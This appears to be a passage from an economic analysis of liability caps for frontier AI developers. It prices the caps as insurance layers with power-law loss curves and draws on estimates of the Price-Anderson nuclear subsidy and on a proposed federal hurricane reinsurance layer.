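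Horst's formula for this case assumes that closing costs nothing. If closing cost $1 billion, the developer would pay up to that much more to stay open, and its gain would be $5.8 billion. Horst also assumes that a plant either runs at full capacity or shuts down, but an AI developer could withhold one dangerous model and keep selling others. If the safer products alone would earn $2 billion, the cap would be worth $2.8 billion to the developer.

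The victims' position changes more. If the developer would have closed without the cap, there would have been no accident to compensate, so the whole expected loss of $7.8 billion a year above the cap results from the law. Because of the law, customers also have products they would otherwise have gone without. Horst concluded that it is impossible to tell from theory alone whether society is better off in this case.

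In one version of the model, a cap raises safety spending. A regulator that wants the industry to survive cannot demand more than firms can afford. Suppose the developer earning $5 billion faces a liability of $400 billion. The required measure costs $3 billion and its expected damages are $2 billion, which leaves nothing for further safety work. A $20 billion cap cuts its expected damages to $100 million and leaves $1.9 billion, which the regulator can require it to spend on safety as well. The owners then gain nothing from the cap, and the subsidy goes into reducing the risk. The argument holds only if the regulator can see what firms spend, compel them to spend more and take nearly all their savings from the cap. Horst assumed perfect observation of spending and conceded that political pressure shapes real liability limits.

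### What a court would have made the developer pay

A cap relieves a developer only of damages that a court would have awarded. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on a state report about frontier AI, lists several reasons a company might never pay for harm it caused: existing law may have gaps, a legislature may grant a safe harbour, federal law may override state law, or nobody may enforce the rules.

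Suppose that victims would win in court only a quarter of the time against the developer that could pay $800 billion. Without a cap, the developer expects to pay $2 billion a year if it skips the safety measure and $4 billion if it buys it, including the measure's $3 billion price. It therefore skips the measure with or without the cap, which now saves it $1.95 billion a year, less than a third of the earlier figure. The threat of a lawsuit would persuade this developer to buy the measure only if victims won more than three-quarters of the time.

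Weil and Arnold disagree with Trout about how often plaintiffs would win. Weil and Arnold expect that it will generally be possible to trace harm from AI to a particular system and hold the company behind it accountable. Trout doubts this for harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because a court could struggle to say which developer caused the damage. On Trout's view, a cap would save developers little in such accidents, although these may be among the worst.

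A law that caps liability can also change the developer's chance of losing in court. Trout's 2024 proposal, for example, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes in exchange for a cap. If strict liability meant that victims always won and the cap were $400 billion, the developer in the example would skip the measure and expect to pay $4 billion a year. It expected to pay $2 billion under the old law, so the new law costs it $2 billion a year. Under strict liability without a cap it would expect to pay $7 billion, so the cap saves it $3 billion. The law could therefore be accurately described as a $3 billion subsidy or a $2 billion burden, and estimates are comparable only if they all value the cap on its own or all compare the whole law with the one it replaces.

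A safe harbour removes the financial reward for any safety measure that the law does not require. Weil and Arnold warned that protecting companies in return for fairly light duties, such as publishing information and allowing outside checks, would have this effect.

### What would be left to collect

In these calculations, *A* is the company's value after the accident. Horst noticed that if an accident destroys a nuclear firm's only plant, the firm's value disappears just as the debt arises, so the threat of liability means little unless the firm has other assets or insurance. An AI catastrophe could also wipe out a developer's value by driving away customers, prompting a government to shut down its models, or causing its best researchers to leave.

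Suppose a developer is worth $800 billion on the stock market and $100 billion after causing an $800 billion loss. A cap of $20 billion would save its owners $80 billion. Using the market value from the day before the loss would put the saving at $780 billion.

Trout describes why the fall could be steep for younger companies. Most of their assets are algorithms, brands, know-how and staff, which often lose much of their value when a firm defaults. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so staff can leave for competitors. In a 2025 survey of company finances, Trout judged it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but plausible that it would bankrupt many of the startups. OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, might have raised the money from investors, or its investors might have rushed to sell. According to The Decoder's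 *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion by June 2026, and it was still burning large amounts of cash. Much of a valuation like that depends on expected future profits, and a catastrophe could end those expectations. A uniform $20 billion cap is therefore worth most to the large, diversified companies and may be worth nothing to a startup that could never have paid $20 billion.

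Bankruptcy also makes owners lose more than victims receive. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion as a going concern after the accident, but only $40 billion once it has gone through bankruptcy and the staff have left. Without the cap, the owners lose $100 billion and the victims collect $40 billion. With a $20 billion cap, the owners keep $80 billion and the victims collect $20 billion. The owners gain four times what the victims lose, because the cap prevents bankruptcy from destroying $60 billion of the company's value. This is a fair argument for caps, but its strength depends on how much value bankruptcy would destroy. If the court kept the company running and gave its shares to the victims, they might receive nearly the full $100 billion, and the cap would then cost them almost as much as it saved the owners.

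### A government expected to pay anyway

Even without the cap, the developer might not have had to pay the whole debt. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse bailouts to a critical economic sector or relief to victims of a major disaster. The state is then an insurer even without a formal agreement, usually without charging a premium, and firms that expect its help have less reason to be careful. Economists call this charity hazard. Trout's main example is the belief before the 2008 financial crisis that some banks were too big to fail.

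A bailout helps the developer's owners, so it gives them some of the protection the cap would have given. Relief for victims does not help the owners if the government can still recover the money from the developer.

Suppose the developer with the $800 billion loss expects a rescue half the time, on terms that leave its owners unharmed. Without a cap, it now expects to pay $4 billion a year without the safety measure and $5 billion with it, so it skips the measure. This implicit guarantee alone lowers its yearly cost from $7 billion to $4 billion. A $20 billion cap, assuming no rescue for so small a debt, lowers the cost further to $0.2 billion. The $3 billion saving from the guarantee and the $3.8 billion saving from the cap add up to the $6.8 billion from before. A cap would be worth more to the developer if the government convinced everybody that it would never rescue an AI company.

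*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability for cross-border AI harm, argues that government delay or inaction after an AI incident may have less catastrophic and less urgent consequences than in a pandemic or a financial crisis. If so, a government could more easily refuse a rescue. The argument is persuasive for a single harmful incident but weaker for a failure that spreads through banks, hospitals and power companies running on the same model, since that would resemble a financial crisis in the respects that matter. The paper also warns that public compensation could socialise losses while profits stay private, and says that few scholars favour fully state-funded schemes unless the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

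Others want politicians to commit in advance to refusing bailouts. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, urge Democrats to reject one if the AI industry crashes. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, tells policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for one. Both have a market crash in mind, but a government that refused to rescue AI companies from bad investments would find it harder to justify protecting them from accident victims' claims.

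OpenAI has sent mixed signals about government support. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of government rescue funds in late 2025 and quickly withdrew it. Altman said that "the market, not the government" would deal with the consequences if the company's bets proved wrong. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was at the same time asking the White House for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity. By June 2026 the company was also discussing a government shareholding with the Trump administration, though they had set no terms. A government that owned shares in OpenAI would lose money on them if it let the company fail, so investors would have more reason to expect a rescue, and a statutory cap would add less to the protection they already expected.

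## Calculating the expected cost of a layer of losses

Once an analyst has decided what the developer would have paid without the cap, they can treat the owners' gain as an insurance layer. In the running example, the layer starts at the cap of $20 billion and ends at $800 billion, the most the company could pay. The examples so far assumed one accident size with one probability, but real accidents could be of any size, and small ones are more likely than large ones. Insurers handle this by working out how often losses reach each part of a layer and adding up the results. The method takes the developer's level of care as given, so an analyst would run it twice, once with the risk expected under the cap and once with the risk expected without it.

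### Pricing a loss that arrives all at once

Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, considered a share whose price mostly moves in small steps but sometimes jumps when important news arrives. He assumed that the jumps arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). A trader who sells options on such a share and hedges by the Black-Scholes method earns a little more than expected in most periods but takes a large loss when the price jumps. The trader could not avoid this loss by using a higher volatility figure. A government that wrote a public layer for AI would be in a similar position, and a decade without claims would be little evidence that it had charged enough.

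Merton could still price the option by assuming, as he later did for untraded assets, that investors can diversify away the unhedged risk. The price is then an average of Black-Scholes prices, one for each possible number of jumps, weighted by the probability of that number. A developer's catastrophe liability stays at zero until an accident happens, so it has no small daily movements and only the jumps need to be priced. On Merton's assumption, the cap is worth its expected payment, discounted at the riskless interest rate.

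Merton also found that the Black-Scholes formula undervalues options that are far from paying, since a single jump can carry the price past a distant strike. Catastrophe caps are options of this kind. Naik and Lee found in *General Equilibrium Pricing of Options on the Market Portfolio with Discontinuous Returns* that when jumps hit the whole market at once, the premium for bearing the risk makes up a significant part of the option's price. That premium is added to the expected payment, which has to be calculated first.

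### Adding up the slices

Suppose only three accidents are possible. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 billion loss, a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $300 billion loss and a 1 in 20,000 chance of a $2 trillion loss. Covering the layer from $20 billion to $800 billion would cost $30 billion, $280 billion and $780 billion respectively. Multiplying each cost by its probability gives $30 million, $56 million and $39 million, so the layer costs $125 million a year on average.

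The same answer comes from cutting the layer into slices and asking how often a loss passes through each one.

| Slice of the layer | Width | Yearly chance that a loss passes through it | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion to $50 billion | $30 billion | 0.125% | $37.5 million |
| $50 billion to $300 billion | $250 billion | 0.025% | $62.5 million |
| $300 billion to $800 billion | $500 billion | 0.005% | $25 million |
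| Whole layer | $780 billion | | $125 million |

The losses from all three accidents pass through the bottom slice, two pass through the middle slice, and only the $2 trillion loss reaches the top slice. Each dollar in the layer is paid whenever the loss is large enough to reach it, so its expected cost in dollars is the chance of a loss that large. Adding up these expected costs for every dollar in the layer gives the expected cost of the whole layer.

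The exceedance curve plots the chance that a loss exceeds *x* against *x*. The expected yearly cost of a layer is the area under the curve between the layer's bottom and top. Lee derives this rule in *The Mathematics of Excess of Loss Coverages and Retrospective Rating* and shows that it matches the longer method of adding up losses by size. He also points out that a loss must pass through a lower layer before it reaches a higher one. A higher layer can therefore never have a larger expected cost than a lower layer of the same width, which is a useful check on any proposed set of prices.

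### A power law for rare losses

Actuaries usually estimate separately how often losses happen (the frequency) and how large each one is (the severity). If the two are independent, the expected yearly cost is the average number of losses per year multiplied by the average payment per loss.

A power law describes both with two numbers. Let the yearly frequency of losses above *x* billion dollars be

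*λx*^(−*α*).

Here *λ* is the frequency of losses above $1 billion, and *α* is the tail exponent, which sets how fast the frequency falls as losses grow. If *α* is 1, losses above $40 billion are half as frequent as losses above $20 billion. They are 35 percent as frequent if *α* is 1.5, and 62 percent as frequent if *α* is 0.7. A lower exponent means very large losses are more frequent. For events this rare, the yearly frequency and the yearly probability are almost equal.

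A power law corresponds to the Pareto distribution, which applies only above some threshold. Riegel's *Pareto Package Vignette*, the guide to a program for pricing reinsurance, calls it probably the most popular distribution for modelling large reinsurance losses. Its use here is an assumption, because no record of AI losses is long enough to show whether they would follow it.

The area under the curve from *K* to *M* is the integral of *λx*^(−*α*) between those limits. Since *x*^(−*α*) integrates to *x*^(1−*α*)/(1 − *α*), the expected yearly cost of the layer is

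*λ* (*M*^(1−*α*) − *K*^(1−*α*)) / (1 − *α*).

When *α* is exactly 1, the integral is a logarithm instead, and the cost is *λ* ln(*M*/*K*).

Suppose that *λ* is 1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. With *K* at 20, *M* at 800 and *α* at 1, the cost is 0.01 × ln 40 = 0.0369 billion dollars, or about $37 million a year. The table shows the results for three exponents.

| Tail exponent | Yearly chance of a loss above $20 billion | Average payment when that happens | Expected yearly cost |
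|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 810 | $135 billion | $166 million |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | $74 billion | $37 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 8,900 | $34 billion | $3.8 million |

Forecasters who chose these three exponents would all agree that a loss above $1 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, but their estimates of the cap's value would differ by up to a factor of 44. With the lowest exponent, losses reach the layer 11 times as often as with the highest, and the average payment is four times as large. Experts also disagree widely about *λ*, and because the cost is proportional to *λ*, that disagreement widens the range further.

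The exponent also determines how much a higher cap would reduce the expected cost. Raising the cap from $20 billion to $40 billion removes 35 percent of the cost if *α* is 1.5 but only 11 percent if it is 0.7, because at the lower exponent most of the cost comes from much larger losses.

### How many losses would settle the exponent

The usual estimate of *α* uses only losses above a threshold *u*. Reinsurers can use their contract's attachment point as *u* (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). Given *n* such losses, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the estimate is *n* divided by the sum of ln(*x*ᵢ/*u*). *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) gives the estimate's standard error as approximately *α*/√*n*.

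Suppose the world had seen ten AI losses above $1 billion and the estimated exponent was 1. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 1.6. The layer in the example would cost $820 million a year at an exponent of 0.4 and $2.5 million a year at 1.6. With a hundred losses, the interval would narrow to about 0.8 to 1.2, but the cost would still range from $14 million to $99 million a year. At the assumed rate of 1 percent a year, ten losses above $1 billion would take about a thousand years to accumulate.

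More data also helps only if it is complete. Riegel simulated 10,000 losses with a true exponent of 2, half of them from a source that reported only losses above three times the threshold. Treating the record as complete gave an estimate of 1.64. A database of AI incidents that missed many smaller losses would likewise make the tail look heavier than it is. Charpentier and Flachaire found in simulations that the usual estimate was substantially biased when the threshold was too low for the power law to hold. A more flexible model fitted better, but its confidence interval was very wide.

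Without a record of losses, an analyst can fit a power law to two forecasts. If an expert puts the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion at 1 percent and above $100 billion at 0.01 percent, the exponent is 1. If the second forecast is 0.1 percent, the exponent is 0.5. The calculation is simple, but it uses the expert's two guesses to estimate the chance of every other size of loss.

### Removing the top

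All these costs depend on the layer ending at $800 billion. The next table shows the expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars, for higher tops and for no top at all, with the bottom still at $20 billion and *λ* at 1 percent.

| Top of the layer | *α* = 0.7 | *α* = 1 | *α* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | 166 | 37 | 3.8 |
| $8 trillion | 412 | 60 | 4.2 |
| $80 trillion | 904 | 83 | 4.4 |
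| None | no finite value | no finite value | 4.5 |

If *α* is 1.5, frequency falls fast enough with size that losses above $800 billion add only $0.7 million a year to the expected cost. If *α* is 1, each tenfold increase in the top of the layer adds the same $23 million a year. If *α* is 0.7, each tenfold increase adds more than the last, so the expected cost grows without limit as the top rises.

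Charpentier and Flachaire's formula for the average has the same break at *α* = 1. When *α* is above 1, the average of all losses above a threshold is *α*/(*α* − 1) times the threshold. That is three times the threshold if *α* is 1.5, 11 times if it is 1.1 and 101 times if it is 1.01. When *α* is 1 or below, no finite average exists. They also report that, when *α* is below 1, the largest loss in a dataset keeps making up a sizeable share of the total, however many losses are added. An average of past losses would therefore never settle, and each new record loss could push it up again.

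The formula gives an infinite expected loss when it is extended to accidents that cost more than everything in the world. Every real payment has a maximum. The developer's owners can lose no more than the company's assets, so their gain from the cap is always finite. The Treasury can pay no more than the legal limit or, if the law promises to pay without limit, what the state could raise. Victims' losses above the public layer are limited only by the total value of what an accident could destroy. The subsidy to the developer is therefore finite even if the expected cost of an AI catastrophe is calculated as infinite.

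A top of $800 billion can mean either that payments stop rising at that loss or that larger losses cannot happen. In the first case, a $5 trillion loss still triggers the full $780 billion payment, and the layer costs about $37 million a year at an exponent of 1. In the second case, it costs about $27 million.

### Longer terms, growing use and shared failures

A cap that lasts ten years gives the developer ten yearly layers. Their expected costs, about $37 million each, add up to $369 million. Discounted at 4 percent a year, with each cost falling at the end of its year, they are worth $299 million today.

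Growth in the use of AI would matter more than discounting. If more customers meant that accidents became 30 percent more frequent each year (an invented rate), the same ten years would be worth $1.18 billion today. Wider use could also make each accident larger. If every loss doubled in size while the cap and the developer's assets stayed the same, the layer's cost would rise by a factor of 2^*α*, which is 2.8 if *α* is 1.5 and 1.6 if it is 0.7. Lee shows that inflation raises the cost of cover above a fixed retention by a larger percentage than it raises total losses. But when *α* is below 1 and the top of the layer is fixed, the layer's cost rises by a smaller percentage than losses do, because much of the extra damage lies above the top. If the cap and the top doubled along with the losses, the cost would exactly double at any exponent.

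The wording of a multi-year cap can matter more than either. Suppose a developer causes $8 billion of ordinary harm every year in many separate incidents. A $20 billion cap on each event would never apply, but a $20 billion cap on the ten-year total would save the developer $60 billion, or an average of $6 billion a year. That is far more than the catastrophe layer is worth in any row of the first table of exponents.

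If one flaw affects five developers at once, the expected cost depends on whether the law applies one shared cap or a separate cap for each developer. Suppose each has its own $20 billion cap, $800 billion in assets and the same risk, with an exponent of 1. Their five layers cost a total of $184 million a year whether or not their accidents are correlated, because expected costs add up either way. But independent accidents lead to a claim on one of the layers about once in 400 years, while accidents that always coincide lead to five claims together about once in 2,000 years, for a total of up to $3.9 trillion.

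A single limit shared by all the developers would also lower the expected cost of the public layer. If the government promised no more than $780 billion for all five together, and their losses were always equal, its expected cost would fall to $109 million a year and the victims would bear the difference. The law must also specify whether the cap applies to each developer or to each event. If the cap were $20 billion and five developers each caused $20 billion of a $100 billion loss, they would pay all of it under individual caps but only $20 billion in total under a single cap for the event.

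### A federal layer for hurricanes and earthquakes

*Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance Contracts against Catastrophic Loss* (Cummins, Lewis and Phillips, 1999) applies this method to a proposed layer of US government reinsurance. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 had cost insurers nearly $31 billion and bankrupted at least ten of them. Under the proposal, which an earlier version of the paper attributes to the Clinton administration, the government would sell insurers one-year contracts covering the part of a disaster's insured losses between $25 billion and $50 billion. Each of 1,000 contracts would pay $1 million for every $1 billion of insured losses above $25 billion, up to $25 million. In financial terms, the buyer would buy a call with a strike of $25 billion and sell a call with a strike of $50 billion.

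The trigger was the insurance industry's total loss, not the buyer's own, so a careless insurer could not raise its payout much by taking on worse risks. A public layer for AI could likewise use total losses across all developers, which would also settle how to count a failure that several of them share.

The economists considered an option-pricing model but rejected it because jumps are difficult to hedge, the value of insured property was known reliably only from the census every ten years, and they expected the adjustment to be small. They based the price on the expected loss instead, arguing that disasters are largely unrelated to financial markets. The government would add its expenses and apply a discount for the delay before any payment. It could also add a charge for risk, so as not to drive out private insurers.

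The estimate used the 71 hurricanes and earthquakes recorded from 1949 to 1994, with losses restated in 1994 property values, minus four that were too small. Extending the trend in frequency gave 2.2 disasters a year. Four standard curves were then fitted to the sizes of the remaining 67 disasters, and under one of them, the Burr 12 distribution, about 1 percent of disasters would exceed $25 billion. At 2.2 disasters a year, the contracts had a 2.2 percent chance of paying in a given year. The average payment when they did was $16.2 billion, so the expected cost was $353 million a year.

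A second set of prices used losses that a private firm, Risk Management Solutions, simulated with engineering and weather models. The simulations averaged 6.7 disasters a year, mainly because the firm expected more earthquakes than the record contained. The table shows the expected yearly cost of the whole $25 billion layer.

| Curve for the size of losses | Historical losses | Simulated losses |
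|---|---|---|
| GB2 | $244 million | $1,020 million |
| Burr 12 | $353 million | $1,758 million |
| Lognormal | $370 million | $453 million |
| Pareto | $3,636 million | $4,635 million |

Cummins and colleagues recommended the Burr 12 and GB2 curves, which generally fitted best, and suggested averaging the two sources. The averages were $1,082 million a year for the Burr 12 and $624 million for the GB2, or 4.3 percent and 2.5 percent of the layer's width. Insurers call this ratio the rate on line.

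The Pareto curve is a power law, and its exponent for the historical losses was 0.328. At that exponent the expected cost of a disaster is infinite, but the layer still has a finite price because it ends at $50 billion. That price is about ten times the prices from the other curves. The exponent also implies a disaster above $25 billion about every six years, although none had happened in 46 years of records. The economists judged the tail too heavy for the data and kept the result as a conservative upper bound. They could recognize the exponent as too extreme because they had 67 losses to compare it with, a check that an analyst pricing an AI layer could not make.

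Sanjiv Das, one of two discussants whose comments appear with the paper, called the remaining weakness the "Star Trek" problem. The largest recorded loss was $18.4 billion, so every price for the layer came from extending a curve beyond the recorded losses. The economists took comfort that historical and simulated losses gave similar average payments. That offers some reassurance about hurricanes, because a model can represent their physics, but AI has no equivalent simulator. The other discussant, James Tilley, doubted that the government could tell, even over the very long run, whether it had set the right price.

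Das suggested contracts that pay a fixed sum whenever a disaster passes the trigger, because in some cases its occurrence is easier to forecast than its size. In the AI example, a fixed payment for any loss above $20 billion would reduce the difference between the expected costs at exponents of 0.7 and 1.5 from a factor of 44 to a factor of 11. But the payment would no longer depend on the size of the loss. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023), a study of insurance that pays according to a measured index, finds that the gap between the payment and the actual loss is generally large when losses have heavy tails. A fixed payment of $74 billion would more than cover the part of a $30 billion loss above the cap, but would leave most of a $2 trillion loss with the victims. Only a public layer could work this way, because a cap's value to the developer always depends on the size of the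 loss.

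## Estimates of the subsidy in the nuclear liability cap

Economists valuing the Price-Anderson liability cap have no record of past disasters like the 67 that Cummins and colleagues fitted curves to when they priced a federal layer for hurricanes and earthquakes. The few who have tried worked backwards from the price of the private insurance that reactor owners buy. Their estimates of the cap's value since Congress raised it in 1988 range from about $3,000 to $22 million a year for each reactor. Mistakes in the calculations account for most of the difference.

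### A curve through two numbers

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, fitted a loss curve to two numbers. The first was the average premium reactor owners paid in 1984, about $0.4 million a year, for insurance against off-site damage between $1 million and $160 million. The second was a 1985 NRC estimate that put the chance of a worst-case accident, with $10 billion of off-site property damage, at 8 in 10 million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

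Part of any premium pays for the insurer's expenses and profit. Dubin and Rothwell took that part to be 30 percent, leaving $0.28 million a year for expected claims. They then assumed that losses follow a log-logistic distribution, in which the probability that a reactor's loss in a year is no more than *L* million dollars is

*F*(*L*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *b* ln *L*))).

A higher *a* makes all accidents rarer, and a higher *b* makes large accidents rarer relative to small ones. For large losses, the chance of exceeding *L* is very close to e^(−*a*) *L*^(−*b*), a power law with tail exponent *b*.

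The curve's two unknowns follow from two known numbers, the insurers' expected claims of $0.28 million a year on their layer and the 8 in 10 million probability of a loss above $10 billion. The subsidy is the expected yearly cost of the layer between the liability cap and $10 billion, which the owners would otherwise have had to insure. Dubin and Rothwell found that the subsidy was worth $60 million per reactor-year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and $22 million after the 1988 reform raised the cap to about $7 billion.

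### A misread contract and a missing term

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Their comment has the same title as the paper it corrected, *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. As Horst presents it, the corrected equation includes the $160 million that insurers pay when an accident's damages exceed that amount. Horst gives the revised estimates as $13.3 million per reactor-year before the reform and $2.3 million after it.

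Horst's unpublished dissertation of 2006 identifies a mistake that both papers shared. To calculate an expected cost, the economists needed the density, which is the probability per million dollars at each size of loss. It is the derivative of *F*:

*f*(*L*) = *F*(*L*) × [1 − *F*(*L*)] × *b*/*L*.

Both papers left out the factor *b*/*L*. Without it, the formula for a large loss gives roughly 1 − *F*(*L*), the chance of any loss bigger than *L*, but the papers used the result as the chance of a loss within a one-million-dollar band around *L*. If *b* is 1.24, the missing factor is about 1/800 at a loss of $1 billion and 1/8,000 at a loss of $10 billion.

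With the term restored, Horst found that *a* is 2.61167 and *b* is 1.24067. The subsidy follows from the layer formula for a power law, with amounts in millions of dollars. Here e^(−*a*) is 0.0734, so the layer between $560 million and $10 billion costs

(0.0734 / 0.24067) × (560^(−0.24067) − 10,000^(−0.24067)) = 0.305 × (0.2181 − 0.1090) = 0.033,

or about $33,000 a year. Replacing 560 with 7,153, the later cap in millions of 1985 dollars, gives about $2,800, which Horst rounds to $0.003 million. The same parameters also return the $0.28 million in claims and the 8 in 10 million chance that Dubin and Rothwell started from, so this part of the dissertation holds up.

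A simple check would have exposed the error in 1990. Accidents in the model cost at most $10 billion, which is $9.44 billion above the $560 million cap. An average subsidy of $60 million a year per reactor would therefore require an accident above the cap at least once every 157 reactor-years, or about every 19 months in a fleet of 100 reactors. The estimate of $13.3 million would still require one about every seven years.

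The published figures can be reproduced from the errors. If the density omits the factor *b*/*L*, insurers pay nothing on accidents above $160 million, and the subsidy includes all of any loss that exceeds the cap instead of only the excess, the model gives $60 million and $21.7 million, which match the 1990 results. Correcting everything except the density gives $13.4 million and $2.3 million, which match the 1998 results, but only if *b* is about −3.6, a value that makes a $10 billion accident thousands of times more likely than a $1 billion one. This reconstruction reproduces all four estimates to within 2 percent, but it is an inference, and other mistakes might produce the same numbers.

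### What the premium implies about accidents

Horst's corrected curve is also hard to believe because it puts the chance of an accident with more than $1 million of off-site damage at 6.8 percent per reactor-year, or about seven such accidents a year in a fleet of 100. A different curve would not solve the problem, since expected claims of $0.28 million per reactor-year would imply an accident every 570 reactor-years even if every accident used up the full $160 million of cover. The NRC's 1985 estimate for a core melt was one in about 3,300 reactor-years, and an earlier study by Denenberg had inferred from insurance prices that insurers expected one accident in 1,700 reactor-years.

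Horst replies that less of the premium was meant for claims. Insurers returned 70 percent of it to owners who went ten years without an accident. If the insurers earned 7 percent a year on the money in the meantime and needed 42 percent of the premium for expenses and profit, only about $90,000 of each $400,000 was left for expected claims. The minimum accident rate then falls to one in about 1,770 reactor-years, close to Denenberg's figure.

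Horst tried two models that allow for the refunds. The first estimates the accident rate, at 2.5 percent per reactor-year, which is still far too high. The second fixes the rate at 0.057 percent, just above the minimum. The lower rate raises the estimated subsidy under the old cap from $28,000 to $239,000, because the premium is the same in both models, and rarer accidents must be larger to account for it.

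The NRC's $10 billion worst case was also doubtful, because it covered property damage but left out deaths and injuries. An Atomic Energy Commission study from the early 1960s had estimated $40.5 billion by including 45,000 deaths, valued at $300,000 each, and 100,000 severe injuries, valued at $100,000 each. Horst reran both refund models with a $500 billion accident at the same probability of 8 in 10 million. Horst called the new amount arbitrary, but it is less extreme than it looks. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, part of a 2008 study of nuclear power, values a death at $5 million and an injury at $2.5 million. At those values, the casualties in the Atomic Energy Commission study alone come to $475 billion.

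The table shows the yearly subsidy per reactor in millions of 1985 dollars.

| Estimate | Worst accident | Cap of $0.56 billion, before the reform | Cap of $7.15 billion, after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $10 billion | 60 | 22 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $10 billion | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Horst, corrected density | $10 billion | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Horst, with refunds | $10 billion | 0.028 | 0.003 |
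| Horst, with refunds and rarer accidents | $10 billion | 0.239 | 0.003 |
| Horst, with refunds | $500 billion | 1.158 | 0.959 |
| Horst, with refunds and rarer accidents | $500 billion | 5.110 | 3.242 |

Whether the 1988 reform nearly ended the subsidy depends on the assumed cost of the worst possible accident, which has never happened. If no accident can cost more than $10 billion, raising the cap to $7.15 billion removes at least nine-tenths of the subsidy in all three of Horst's models, because at most $2.85 billion of losses can fall above the cap. If an accident can cost $500 billion, the reform removes between 17 and 37 percent.

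Horst warned that the results depend on the assumed curve, the worst case and its probability, and the assumption that reactor safety had not changed since 1985. The results also use the full-payment baseline that Horst rejects.

### Heyes on his own estimate

Anthony Heyes reviewed the evidence in the magazine Regulation in 2002, when Congress was deciding whether to renew the Act. He knew of only two formal attempts to measure the subsidy, one of which was his own three-page comment correcting the other. He described the two estimates as "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed."

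Heyes mainly objected to the idea that premiums reveal hidden knowledge. Economists often infer what people know from what they do, and Dubin and Rothwell's method treats insurers as if they knew the true odds of a nuclear accident and set the premium accordingly. Heyes thought the insurers knew no more about the odds of a catastrophe than the economists did, a situation he called "symmetric ignorance".

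The objection applies more strongly to some parts of the curve than others. Insurers had decades of small claims to learn from, so their premium may be a useful guide to $5 million accidents. But a catastrophe adds at most $160 million to what they pay, so they had little reason to work out whether it would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Because of that limit, the premium would be a poor guide to the top of the curve even if insurers were well informed.

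Heyes personally thought the subsidy could be anywhere between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, and he did not think his own lower figure was nearer the truth than the one he had corrected. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the range equals $39 million to $2.4 billion per reactor-year. The top of the range cannot be right as an expected cost. If accidents cost no more than $500 billion each, it would imply one about every two years among the 103 reactors then covered, while the bottom would imply one about every 120 years.

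The article in Regulation may also contain a unit error. It says that the 1998 paper implied a subsidy of perhaps 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would be $160 million to $240 million per reactor-year, but Horst reports $13.3 million and $2.3 million. Adjusted for inflation to 2001, $13.3 million comes to about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, so Heyes may have meant two to three tenths of a cent. It is unclear whether the wider range contains the same error.

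Heyes had no doubt that some subsidy existed. The economist Benjamin Zycher had argued in 1992 that there would be no actual subsidy until an accident exceeded the limit. Heyes replied that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

### The $3 billion figure and later estimates

The Energy Information Administration's *Federal Energy Subsidies* (1992), a US energy department report, put the Price-Anderson subsidy at $3.05 billion a year in 1991 dollars, relying on Dubin and Rothwell. People have cited the report both for this figure and for the claim that it did not attempt an estimate. The confusion comes from a passage a few pages later, which mentions a 1983 NRC study that had called the cap a subsidy and then notes that "a quantification of the amount of the subsidy was not attempted." In context, this remark describes the NRC's study.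 The page references are in *Is the Price-Anderson Act a Subsidy?*, a fact sheet from the Safe Energy Communication Council, a coalition that includes Greenpeace and the Sierra Club.

The $3.05 billion is therefore not an independent finding. It comes to about $28 million for each of roughly 110 reactors, which is close to Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million adjusted for six years of inflation. Horst's models instead give a total between $0.3 million and $360 million a year in 1985 dollars.

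Ralph Winter, an economist testifying as an expert, cited the same $22 million in a Canadian court in the 1990s, when the City of Toronto and others challenged Canada's nuclear liability cap. He had made no estimate for Canada, and said the American figure was equal to about half the capital cost of a reactor. The fact sheet gives it as $32 million in 2001 dollars. A reader who saw the energy department's report, the court testimony and the fact sheet separately could easily have mistaken them for three estimates that agreed.

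A few estimates are not based on the 1990 paper. According to the fact sheet, in 1975 the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, compared existing premiums with the estimated cost of insurance without the limit. It found a subsidy of $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor-year in 2001 dollars, depending on how many reactors shared a site. That is about $210,000 to $265,000 in 1985 dollars, the same range as Horst's estimate that assumes refunds and rarer accidents. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because the auditors also had to assume what insurers would charge for cover they had never sold.

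The Congressional Budget Office based its estimate on engineering studies rather than premiums. It took the probability of fatal accidents from the NRC's analysis of the Surry plant in Virginia, and the injuries and property damage from a simulated release at the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. It estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor-year, or roughly 0.1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant, and warned against treating the figure as precise.

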